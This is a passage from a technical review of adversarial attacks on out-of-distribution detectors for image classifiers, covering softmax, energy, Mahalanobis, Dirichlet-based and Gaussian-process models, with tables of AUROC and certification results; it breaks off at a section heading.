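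Sehwag and colleagues speculate that the network's gradients gave PGD no useful direction. When a preprocessing step hides the gradient, an attacker can often replace that step with a smooth approximation during the attack. Here the trained network would be hiding the gradient, so there would be no separate step to replace. The training objective is a plausible cause, because a network that gives nearly uniform probabilities across a region leaves PGD little gradient to follow there.

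Results from other networks with similar training objectives support this explanation. The network that Hein and colleagues trained to give low-confidence predictions on noise gave confident ones after PGD, and a network trained on real outlier images also failed when Chen and colleagues attacked it. These are different models, so the explanation remains unproven. Still, 47.5% is best treated as a lower bound on the calibrated classifier's miss rate at ε = 16.

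Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network to classify perturbed ID images correctly. At ε = 8, the attack reached its random target class for 22.9% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, 54.9% of VOC12 images and 87.9% of noise images. The successful noise images had a mean confidence of 0.86, close to the classifier's average of 0.93 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's resistance to label attacks on CIFAR-10 images therefore did not extend to VOC12 or noise images. MNIST was again an exception, with an attack success rate of 5.1%.

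All of these figures come from the preprint. The same seven researchers published the work in November 2019 under a different title, *Analyzing the robustness of open-world machine learning* (Sehwag, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2019). A follow-up, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), tested six detectors and found that deep features help detection, but most detectors still accept many OOD images from a deliberately diverse collection. It also reports a success rate close to 100% for an attack that targets the classifier and detector together.

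### Attacks in both directions at once

Chen and colleagues restricted the attacker far more. Their default budget was 1/255, so each colour value could change by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, and PGD ran for only ten steps from a random start. They used DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and on GTSRB (German traffic signs, 43 classes). For each training dataset, they averaged the results over six OOD datasets.

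They also tested outlier exposure, which resembles calibrated training but uses real images from a large web collection as OOD examples. The table shows AUROC before and after the attacks.

| Detector | Traffic signs, no attack | Traffic signs, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.985 | 0.733 | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.011 |
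| Mahalanobis | 0.983 | 0.705 | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.011 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.015 |

A perturbation of one colour step (1/255) was enough to reverse the ranking of ID and OOD images on CIFAR-10. The effect was larger on CIFAR-100, where MSP had an AUROC of 0.024 at the same budget. At 4/255, every detector gave nearly all perturbed OOD images higher confidence than perturbed ID images.

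Chen and colleagues perturbed every ID image to look OOD and every OOD image to look ID, and they report only the combined result. Their AUROC therefore measures detection against an attacker who controls all the inputs, whereas many real attackers would need to attack in only one direction. Sehwag and colleagues left the ID images unperturbed, so their miss rates aren't comparable with these results.

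How reassuring the traffic-sign results are depends on the metric. Under attack, the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 0.705, but the share of OOD images it accepted rose from 1.31% to 100% at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. This threshold is looser under attack because it is set on perturbed ID images, which have lower scores. A system with a threshold fixed on clean images would accept fewer OOD images and reject more of the perturbed traffic signs.

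On CIFAR-10, ODIN and Mahalanobis scored somewhat better than MSP when the attack could change each colour value by up to 1/255. Preprocessing may explain part of this advantage, because ODIN's preprocessing step changes each value by a third of that amount and the attack does not account for it. At 4/255, where the step is tiny by comparison, the advantage almost disappeared.

Chen and colleagues also ran an ordinary label attack on ID images at 1/255 to test how often the detectors would reject the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected 4% to 13% of them, compared with 5% of clean images by construction. On CIFAR-100, MSP rejected just 0.06%, so the attack left most images with higher confidence than clean ones. By their definition, the detector is right to accept these images, but it gives no warning that the classifier has mislabeled them.

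### Label attacks on newer detectors

Researchers have since proposed many post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a classifier that is already trained. The energy score replaces the largest probability with log Σ exp(zₖ), a smooth version of the largest logit. Nearest-neighbour detection (KNN) measures the distance from an input's features to the closest features in the training set. ReAct and ASH modify the network's activations before computing a score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, while ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest.

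Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 such detectors, including all of these. They attacked only the classifier, altering ID images to change the predicted label, with no detector term in the loss. They then measured how well each detector separated the attacked images from clean ones, so their experiments contain no semantic shift.

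The budget for PGD and FGSM was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool, another attack, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. PGD and DeepFool changed the predicted label of more than 99.8% of images. The table gives AUROC for selected detectors on ResNet classifiers, where the detectors should reject the attacked images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool |
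|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| ReAct | 0.452 | 0.042 | 0.741 | 0.629 |
| ASH | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.700 | 0.609 |
| KNN | 0.692 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |

On ImageNet, almost every PGD image had an energy score that indicated it was more in-distribution than the clean images. PGD keeps raising the classification loss after the label has changed, which it can do by pushing the logit of a wrong class very high. Logit-based detectors treat such high logits as evidence that an image is in-distribution.

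An AUROC of 0.001 also means that clean and attacked images are almost perfectly separable. A detector that rejected unusually *high* energy scores would catch nearly all of these PGD images. The original detector therefore failed on this attack more because of its decision rule than because the logits lacked information. But an attacker who knew about the new rule could stop the attack once the logits reached a normal level.

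The Mahalanobis detector shows the opposite pattern. It caught PGD images almost perfectly on ImageNet, presumably because PGD pushes features in directions where the training data hardly varies. Against DeepFool and FGSM, it performed close to chance. Its success therefore depends on how the attacker changes the label, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

KNN held up better than the logit-based detectors under PGD, but this doesn't show much about how it would fare against an attack aimed at KNN itself. Such an attack could choose a training image and move the input's features towards that image's features. ReAct and ASH compute their scores with ordinary network operations, so an attacker with the weights could also optimise those scores directly. Lorenz and colleagues propose a four-level testing scheme with adaptive attacks at the last level, and recommend testing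 every new detector against at least strong label attacks.

Lorenz and colleagues classify their attacked images as covariate shift and want detectors to reject them, so they count the low scores as failures, but Chen and colleagues would not.

### Attacks on the newer scores themselves

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked the detection scores directly and reported the two directions separately. They ran 40 steps of PGD against each score on a ResNet-18, lowering the score for ID images in one test and raising it for OOD images in the other. Besides MSP, ODIN and energy, they tested GEN, a generalised entropy of the probabilities, and fDBD, which estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, were:

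| Score | ID attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 4/255 | ID attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| ODIN | 0.504 | 0.259 | 0.248 | 0.056 |
| Energy | 0.512 | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.032 |
| GEN | 0.524 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| fDBD | 0.589 | 0.435 | 0.355 | 0.179 |

Newer scores based on logits gave no real protection. Energy did slightly worse than MSP when the attacker perturbed OOD images. It also has a weakness that softmax scores lack, because adding the same amount to every logit raises the energy score without changing any probability. The boundary-based score, fDBD, degraded more slowly, but at a perturbation size of 8/255 it also tended to rank OOD images as more in-distribution than the in-distribution images.

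On CIFAR-10, it was easier to make OOD images pass as ID than to make ID images be rejected as OOD, but this doesn't hold generally. On CIFAR-100, energy fell to 0.021 when Stoica and colleagues attacked the ID images at 8/255, and to 0.052 when they attacked the OOD images.

Their results at the smallest budget, 2/255, give a rough idea of how much attacking both ID and OOD images contributed to the results of Chen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, MSP kept an AUROC of 0.684 when only the ID images were attacked and 0.578 when only the OOD images were. Chen and colleagues attacked both at the same budget and measured 0.012. The network, the OOD datasets and the number of steps also differed, so attacking both sets doesn't explain the whole gap. But small shifts in both sets of scores can reverse the ranking of ID and OOD images, while a shift in only one set makes the ranking less reliable.

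Stoica and colleagues also argue that ODIN's preprocessing, which raises scores, gives some protection against attacks that raise them too. Their table for CIFAR-100 at 4/255 fits this, with an AUROC of 0.314 for ODIN and 0.218 for MSP when OOD images are attacked, but their text swaps ODIN's figures for the two attack directions. The protection is also slight, since 0.314 is still worse than guessing.

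Their own detector, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of an input, takes the median of the copies' scores and adds a bonus if the copies agree and the median is high enough. With fDBD as the underlying score, it kept an AUROC of 0.59 in both directions at 8/255. The noise worsens detection on clean images. With GEN as the underlying score, clean AUROC was 0.847 at the chosen noise level and 0.912 at a quarter of that level.

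The main tests of ROSS attacked the underlying score, not ROSS itself. In a separate test at 4/255, Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS directly, using a gradient averaged over random noise. This adaptive attack left the AUROC about 3 points higher than the main attack did. The best adaptive attack must be at least as strong as the main attack, because an attacker who knows about ROSS can reuse the main attack's perturbation. The averaged gradient was therefore a poor way to search, and a better search might lower the AUROC of 0.59.

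Some attackers need to change an ID image's predicted label and evade the detector at the same time. *TriScore* (2026) describes such an attack on a detector that combines energy with a boundary measure and a check of consistency under image transformations. The attack raises the classification loss while moving the detection score towards the ID side. It scales both gradients to unit length before combining them, so a single weight controls the balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Differentiating one part of the boundary measure would require second derivatives, so the attack uses a standard workaround. It recomputes that part at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient.

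*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also adds a detector term to the loss, minimising cross-entropy plus λ times the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With λ = 0, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of the perturbed images at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean ones. With a very small λ, it flagged none, and the attack on the classifier still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged none. The Energy detector missed every image even though the attack did not target it.

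The perturbations in that experiment are large, with an L2 norm of about 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly seven times the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The images are also not ordinary OOD inputs. For small perturbations of ordinary OOD and ID images, the experiments of Chen and colleagues are still better evidence against the Mahalanobis detector, which fell from 0.885 to 0.325 when each colour value moved by at most one step.

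## Attack experiments on Dirichlet-based models

The detector in a Dirichlet-based model can reject an input for lack of evidence even when one class has a high predicted probability, so an attacker has to make the model assign the input more evidence than it should.

### From network outputs to a count of evidence

The network's outputs α₁, …, α_K define a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors p, whose density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ−1). With α = (1, 1, 1), every probability vector is equally likely. With α = (20, 1, 1), the distribution concentrates on vectors that strongly favour the first class. The model predicts the mean of this distribution, which gives class k a probability of αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the α values.

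The interpretation as a count comes from Bayes' rule. If someone starts from (1, 1, 1) and observes 19 examples of the first class, the updated distribution is (20, 1, 1). The amount by which each value exceeds the starting 1 is called a pseudo-count. It is only a "pseudo" count because the network computes α from the pixels at prediction time, with the same kind of layers as any other classifier, rather than by counting examples.

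Kopetzki and colleagues study three uncertainty scores. The simplest is α₀ itself, also called the precision, which should be low for OOD inputs. The second is the differential entropy,

Σ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σ (αₖ − 1)(ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀)),

where Γ is the gamma function and ψ the derivative of its logarithm. It measures how widely the distribution spreads over the possible probability vectors. The third is the mutual information between the label and p, which is the epistemic part of the split given earlier, with p in place of the weights:

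−Σ (αₖ/α₀)(ln(αₖ/α₀) − ψ(αₖ + 1) + ψ(α₀ + 1)).

The differential entropy of a Dirichlet distribution is easy to compute by hand when its parameters are whole numbers. For (1, 1, 1), it is −ln 2, or about −0.69. For (20, 1, 1), it is −ln(20 × 21) + 19 × (1/20 + 1/21), or about −4.19.

| α | α₀ | Probability of first class | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.265 |
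| (20, 1, 1) | 22 | 0.91 | −4.19 | 0.038 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 60 | 0.33 | −2.93 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show that the scores can disagree. The distribution (20, 20, 20) has nearly three times as much evidence as (20, 1, 1), but its differential entropy is higher, because differential entropy also falls as the prediction becomes more confident. An attacker can therefore lower differential entropy by adding evidence, concentrating the evidence on one class, or doing both.

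A third way to lower the differential entropy is to push the αₖ below 1, if the network can output such values. For α = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the differential entropy is about −13.0, far lower than for (20, 1, 1), even though there is almost no evidence. It is this low because the density is concentrated at the corners of the simplex. Models that compute αₖ = exp(zₖ) from logits allow values below 1, but models that add pseudo-counts to a starting value of 1 do not.

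If a Dirichlet-based model uses exponential outputs, its average prediction is the ordinary softmax, and the log of its precision α₀ is the energy score from the previous section. Attacking the precision is therefore the same as attacking the energy score.

### Four ways to train the evidence

Training labels show which class is correct but not how large α₀ should be. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential deep learning, lists three remedies for unreliable uncertainty estimates: OOD examples during training, distillation from other models, and density estimation. Of the four models Kopetzki and colleagues attacked, three each use one of these remedies, and EvNet uses none.

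- PriorNet (Prior Network) trains on ID and OOD examples. Its loss is a KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and a target. For an ID example, the target has α = 10 for the correct class and 1 for the others. For an OOD example, every α is 1.
- PostNet (Posterior Network) estimates densities. An encoder reduces the image to a few features, and one normalizing flow per class, a type of network that models a probability density, computes how typical those features are of the class. The density times the number of training examples in the class gives the pseudo-count. With 5,000 examples and a density of 0.0038, the class gets 19 pseudo-counts and α = 20. The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, so it discourages unnecessary certainty.
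- DDNet distils an ensemble. Several networks each predict a probability vector for the same image, and DDNet learns the Dirichlet distribution under which those vectors are most likely. If the networks agree, α₀ is high. Kopetzki and colleagues distilled five networks.
- EvNet (evidential network) minimises the expected squared error between the correct label, written as a vector of zeros and a one, and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution.

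EvNet's loss makes its evidence hard to interpret as a count of examples. The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average prediction plus a variance, Σ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(α₀ + 1), where p̄ₖ = αₖ/α₀. For any fixed average prediction that is less than certain, the loss keeps falling as α₀ grows, no matter how few examples the network has seen. The growth continues until extra regularisation stops it or training ends.

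Speed is a major attraction of these models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, Charpentier (2024) measured how long different models took to process a batch of 4,096 CIFAR-10 images. A prior network or a distilled ensemble took 62 milliseconds, PostNet took 89, and an ordinary ensemble of five networks took 362.

### Datasets and budgets

Kopetzki and colleagues used two image datasets and two tables of measurements. They paired each with its own OOD data and used separate OOD data to train PriorNet.

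| ID data | OOD data at test time | OOD data for training PriorNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
| MNIST digits | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | FashionMNIST (clothes) |
| Sensorless Drive, 49 motor measurements, 8 classes | Classes 10 and 11 | Class 9 |
| Segment, 18 attributes of image regions, 5 classes | "Sky" | "Window" |

The CIFAR-10 models used VGG16, a convolutional network, and every result is an average over five training runs. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with radii from 0.1 to 4. The radii in the main tables make sense only as L2 norms, because input values lie between 0 and 1 and an L∞ radius of 1 would already allow any change.

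On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.1 is tiny. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, it changes each by less than half a colour step, while a radius of 0.5 changes each by 2.3 steps. The usual 8/255 budget corresponds to a radius of up to 1.74. On the tabular data, large radii barely limit the attacker. Valid Segment inputs are at most 4.2 apart, so a radius of 4 lets the attacker replace nearly the whole input.

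### Label attacks and the uncertainty they leave behind

The attacks in the first experiments changed the predicted class without targeting the uncertainty estimate. Kopetzki and colleagues used AUC-PR to measure whether a model stays more certain about its correct predictions than about its wrong ones. They counted correct predictions as positive and scaled the results to 100.

The scores drop sharply under attack, but part of the drop is automatic. The baseline for guessing is the share of positives, which here is the model's accuracy, and label attacks reduce accuracy. The results for α₀ on CIFAR-10 need to be compared with that baseline and with the lowest possible value:

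| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD at 0.5 | AUC-PR of α₀, PGD at 0.5 | Lowest possible AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 89.5% | 13.2% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| PriorNet | 88.2% | 54.0% | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| DDNet | 86.1% | 20.5% | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| EvNet | 89.8% | 11.5% | 10.2 | 6.0 |

For DDNet and EvNet, evidence had become almost useless for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. For PostNet and PriorNet, it was almost fully misleading, with wrong predictions receiving more evidence than correct ones. At a radius of 0.1, PostNet's evidence was still useful, with an AUC-PR of 88.6 at an accuracy of 73.5%.

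The experiments also tested whether uncertainty estimates can be used to detect perturbed images. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, random guessing scores 50 and a fully reversed ranking scores 30.7. On CIFAR-10, PostNet's differential entropy scored 66.9 at a radius of 0.2 but only 32.9 at a radius of 1, where PostNet was more certain about almost every perturbed image than about the clean ones. PGD had pushed the features past the decision boundary into a dense region of the wrong class, much as it pushes logits to extreme values in an ordinary network.

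How well a model detects adversarial inputs depends heavily on the type of attack. On Sensorless Drive at a radius of 0.5, FGSM reduced PostNet's accuracy to 10.9% and PGD reduced it to 4.0%. PostNet detected the FGSM inputs almost perfectly, with an AUC-PR of 99.9, but scored 36.9 on the PGD inputs, so testing with FGSM alone would have made its detection look excellent.

Kopetzki and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that none of the models can detect PGD label attacks with any uncertainty measure. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, PostNet scored 80.7 with mutual information, compared with 31.2 with differential entropy. PriorNet scored 97.1 on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, but it still classified 97.4% of those images correctly, so most of its detections would be false alarms under Chen and colleagues' definition. Neither attack was designed to keep the uncertainty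 low.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

In the main experiments, PGD raised or lowered the differential entropy directly. Kopetzki and colleagues perturbed either the ID inputs or the OOD inputs and left the other set clean, so the results separate the two directions. The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN were:

| Model | No attack | ID attacked, 0.1 | ID attacked, 0.5 | ID attacked, 4 | OOD attacked, 0.1 | OOD attacked, 0.5 | OOD attacked, 4 |
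|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.870 | 0.719 | 0.302 | 0.097 | 0.710 | 0.335 | 0.194 |
| PriorNet | 0.624 | 0.482 | 0.138 | 0.003 | 0.480 | 0.148 | 0.016 |
| DDNet | 0.870 | 0.760 | 0.293 | 0.004 | 0.781 | 0.262 | 0.001 |
| EvNet | 0.880 | 0.691 | 0.246 | 0.042 | 0.720 | 0.479 | 0.240 |

At a radius of 0.5, well inside the usual budget, every model ranked perturbed inputs worse than guessing would, in both directions.

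PostNet's density estimates offered little protection on images. Charpentier proves that a closely related model, NatPN, becomes highly uncertain far from the training data, and finds that both models detect inputs far outside the valid range almost perfectly. The proof doesn't cover small changes to a given image. The density depends on the encoder's features, and PostNet has only six. A small change in the pixels can change these features a lot, and the flow then correctly assigns a high density to features that belong to a CIFAR-10 class.

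These results can be roughly compared with ordinary softmax confidence (MSP), for which Stoica and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.251 when they perturbed OOD images by up to 4/255. At an L2 radius of 1, which includes all such perturbations, DDNet scored 0.051, PriorNet 0.066, PostNet 0.303 and EvNet 0.421. The networks and OOD images differed, so the ranking means little, but the scores show no sign of a consistent advantage for Dirichlet-based models.

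EvNet's better results also depend on the score. When α₀ replaced differential entropy as both the detector's score and the attacker's target, EvNet's AUROC was 0.612 without an attack and 0.294 when OOD images were perturbed by only 0.1. The poor result even on clean data is consistent with EvNet's training loss, which does not tie total evidence to the amount of data.

The models were much more robust on MNIST. At a radius of 0.5, PriorNet and DDNet kept an AUROC of at least 0.97 whether the attack changed ID or OOD images. At a radius of 4, PriorNet kept an AUROC of 0.849 under attacks on OOD images, but attacks on ID images reduced all four models to below 0.5. The same models failed on photographs at much smaller radii, so robustness on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

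On the tabular data, DDNet and PriorNet failed to detect OOD inputs even without an attack. DDNet had an AUROC of 0.210 on Sensorless Drive and 0.041 on Segment, and PriorNet had 0.281 and 0.171. Their low scores under attack are therefore not evidence that they are vulnerable to it. PostNet and EvNet worked on clean tabular data, so their scores under attack are a better test of vulnerability. At a radius of 0.1 on Sensorless Drive, PostNet's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.491 when the attack perturbed ID inputs and to 0.572 when it perturbed OOD inputs.

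When the attacker perturbed Sensorless Drive OOD inputs, PostNet's AUROC fell to 0.273 at a radius of 0.5 but rose to 0.995 at a radius of 4. The true worst case at a radius of 4 is at most 0.273, because the larger radius permits every perturbation that the smaller one does. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density-based design explains the good scores at large radii, but PGD probably missed the stronger perturbations because of gradient masking. It likely moved the inputs into empty regions where the density is almost zero and its gradient gives no direction back.

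### What an AUC-PR of 15.4 means

The main results in the 2020 preprint use AUC-PR, not AUROC. Attacking the SVHN images lowers PostNet's score from 81.8 to 60.5 at a radius of 0.1 and to 23.3 at 0.5. The scores for DDNet and PriorNet eventually level off at 15.4.

Whether 15.4 is the lowest possible value depends on the share of positives, π. In the worst ranking, every negative comes before every positive. By the time a detector with this ranking has found a fraction r of the positives, it has already returned all the negatives, so its precision is rπ/(rπ + 1 − π). Averaging over r from 0 to 1 gives

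minimum AUC-PR = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) · ln(1 − π).

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032. If ID images are the positives, π is 10,000/36,032, or 0.278, and the minimum score is 0.154. The reported 15.4 therefore means that the ranking is completely reversed. PostNet's 23.3 at a radius of 0.5 is already below the 27.8 expected from guessing.

This reading conflicts with the preprint's text, which gives OOD inputs the label 1 and so makes them the positive class. The other datasets allow a check, if the standard test sets, a 20% test split of the tabular ID data and all the rows from the OOD classes went into the evaluation:

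| Data | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Minimum if ID is positive | Minimum if OOD is positive | Lowest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 10,000 | 26,032 | 15.4 | 50.8 | 15.4 |
| Sensorless Drive | about 8,510 | 10,638 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 26.5 |
| MNIST and KMNIST | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Segment | 330 | 330 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |

The Segment minimum is slightly above the formula's 30.7 because the test set is small. With OOD as the positive class, scores of 15.4 and 26.5 would be impossible for test sets of these sizes. The published numbers almost certainly count ID inputs as positive, although the text labels OOD as positive. The AUROC results, which do not depend on this choice, show the same collapse.

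### Certificates that can be correct or wrong

Kopetzki and colleagues also computed certificates with randomized smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, lets the detector classify each copy as ID or OOD, and takes a majority vote. If at least a share q of noisy copies would get the majority decision, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

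can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, σ = 0.1 and q = 0.99 give a radius of about 0.23.

The certificate guarantees only that small perturbations won't change the detector's decision, so a detector can be certifiably wrong about an image. Kopetzki and colleagues call such inputs worse than adversarial examples. They set each model's threshold to maximise accuracy on validation data. The following percentages are for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with normally trained models.

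| Model | ID certified as ID, σ = 0.1 | ID certified as OOD, σ = 0.1 | OOD certified as OOD, σ = 0.1 | ID certified as ID, σ = 0.5 | ID certified as OOD, σ = 0.5 | OOD certified as OOD, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 15.9 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 74.9 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 35.1 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 41.6 | 77.6 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 43.0 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 82.8 | 94.3 |

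(The preprint does not separate wrongly certified ID inputs from wrongly certified OOD inputs. The assignment here follows from the numbers, which add up to nearly 100% with the correctly certified ID inputs.)

Kopetzki and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which each model is robust on either ID or OOD data. For two of the models at σ = 0.5, a simpler explanation is that they ignore their input, since PostNet rejects every noisy image and PriorNet accepts every one. Their decisions are therefore perfectly stable, which gives PostNet a perfect certificate on OOD data and PriorNet a perfect certificate on ID data.

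One measure of how well a detector separates ID from OOD inputs under attack is the percentage of ID inputs certified as ID plus the percentage of OOD inputs certified as OOD. A detector that makes the same decision for every input scores 100, and a perfect one scores 200. At σ = 0.1, normally trained models score between 87 and 123. By this measure, the smoothed detectors barely separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN and have little certified robustness.

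MNIST models do well on both ID and OOD images when there is little noise, so the trade-off is not universal. At σ = 0.1, PriorNet correctly certified 97.0% of ID images and 98.7% of OOD images, with average radii close to the procedure's maximum. At σ = 0.5, it correctly certified only 3.0% of ID images but all the OOD images, because noise that strong makes digits look OOD too.

### Training with attacks and training with noise

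Kopetzki and colleagues tried three kinds of robust training, adding PGD examples that target the label, PGD examples that target the differential entropy, or copies with random noise.

Training on label attacks gave little protection against attacks on uncertainty. With SVHN images attacked at a radius of 0.1, AUC-PR rose from 60.5 to 63.8 for PostNet and from 72.0 to 72.7 for DDNet, but fell from 40.7 to 17.1 for PriorNet, close to the minimum of 15.4. The certificates did not improve much either: the two correctly certified shares never summed to more than 126 across both kinds of adversarial training, all models and all noise levels.

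Noise training worked better than the preprint's summary suggests. The summary correctly stresses that no training method consistently reduced the share of wrongly certified inputs. At σ = 0.2, for instance, noise training raised DDNet's share from 10.1% to 40.5%. But it also raised the share of OOD images that DDNet certified correctly from 8.7% to 88.1%. The sum of the correctly certified percentages for ID and OOD images rose from 97 to 146, and it rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and noise level. With noise training at σ = 0.1, PostNet correctly certified 63.3% of ID images and 93.4% of OOD images.

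The gain is real but modest, and it comes partly from matching the training data to the test, since the detector always receives noisy images under smoothing. PostNet's average certified radius at that noise level was 0.26 on both classes, equivalent to changing every value by about 1.2 colour steps.

Kopetzki and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in the version of the paper published at ICML in 2021. They report that adversarial training has a minor effect but that an approach based on median smoothing significantly increases robustness. Median smoothing takes the median of the uncertainty scores for many noisy copies of the input, whereas the preprint's procedure takes a vote on a decision. If a perturbation has an L2 norm of at most ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the scores for noisy copies of the original input. For ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, these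 are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the decision cannot change.

The bound applies to the score before anyone chooses a threshold, so it avoids part of the preprint's difficulty. But it holds for the smoothed detector, not the original network. It also requires many evaluations per input, so it loses the speed that made Dirichlet-based models attractive.

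### Newer evidential networks

Later work still often uses evidence to detect attacks. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a detector of adversarial inputs for vision sensors. It reports that perturbed inputs consistently raised the predictive entropy of its evidential classifier above the 0.23 measured on clean samples. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, and patch-based, geometric and functional changes. The paper interprets the increase as a sign that the model separates epistemic uncertainty caused by the attack from normal variability. Predictive entropy cannot support that interpretation because it measures total uncertainty, which also rises when an input is merely ambiguous. The classifier also needs to be tested against an attack that changes the label while keeping entropy low, since the PGD attacks of Kopetzki and colleagues made PostNet more certain although they were not designed to.

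*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) examines a penalty, used in many evidential networks, that discourages evidence for incorrect classes. Its experiments apply FGSM of increasing strength to a CIFAR-100 model trained for 200 epochs and track accuracy and vacuity. Vacuity is K/α₀, so it is 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.14 for (20, 1, 1). Ideally, vacuity rises as accuracy falls. Even if it does, the Sensorless Drive results show that a model can detect FGSM attacks but miss PGD attacks.

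The paper's more informative finding is that the benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, and that some settings make the training ineffective. A plausible reason is that a network can keep the penalty low on a difficult perturbed image by producing no evidence for any class, without learning the correct answer. The finding also fits Kopetzki and colleagues' weak results with adversarial training, and it means that failure at one penalty strength does not rule out success at another.

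*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) combines evidential learning and adversarial training for selective classification, in which a model may abstain when its uncertainty is high. Progress on that task may not carry over to OOD detection. In ordinary selective classification, every input has a correct class, so the model only has to flag inputs it is likely to misclassify. OOD detection also requires it to assign little evidence to inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a house number perturbed so that its features resemble those of a truck.

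## Gaussian processes on raw inputs: attack experiments and proved bounds

Unlike PostNet, a Gaussian process (GP) applied directly to the inputs has no learned features, so its uncertainty depends on distances between the inputs themselves. An attacker can still exploit the GP because small changes to thousands of input values add up to a large distance.

### Posterior mean and variance

In a GP's distribution over functions, the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on N inputs with outputs y, the GP predicts a normal distribution for the function's value at a new input x. With a prior mean of zero, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, give its mean and variance as

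μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, kₓ holds those between x and each training input, and σ² is the noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of x's similarities to the training inputs. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x) and falls by the amount that the training inputs explain. It depends on where those inputs lie but not on their labels y, which don't appear in its formula.

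A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With ℓ = 1 and one noise-free training point at 0, the variance is

v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²).

The variance is 0 at the training point, 0.632 at x = 1 and 0.982 at x = 2. An attacker who moves an input from 2 to 1.9 lowers it only to 0.973.

The formulas assume normally distributed noise, which class labels do not have, so a GP classifier passes a latent function through a sigmoid to get a class probability. The posterior over the latent function then has no exact formula. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak, while expectation propagation (EP) fits one to the posterior's overall mean and variance. Both give a latent mean μ and variance v of the same form as above. With a probit sigmoid, the probability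 of the first of two classes is Φ(μ/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. A latent mean of 2 gives a probability of 0.97 if the variance is 0.1, but only 0.84 if the variance is 3.

### The same budget in 3,072 dimensions

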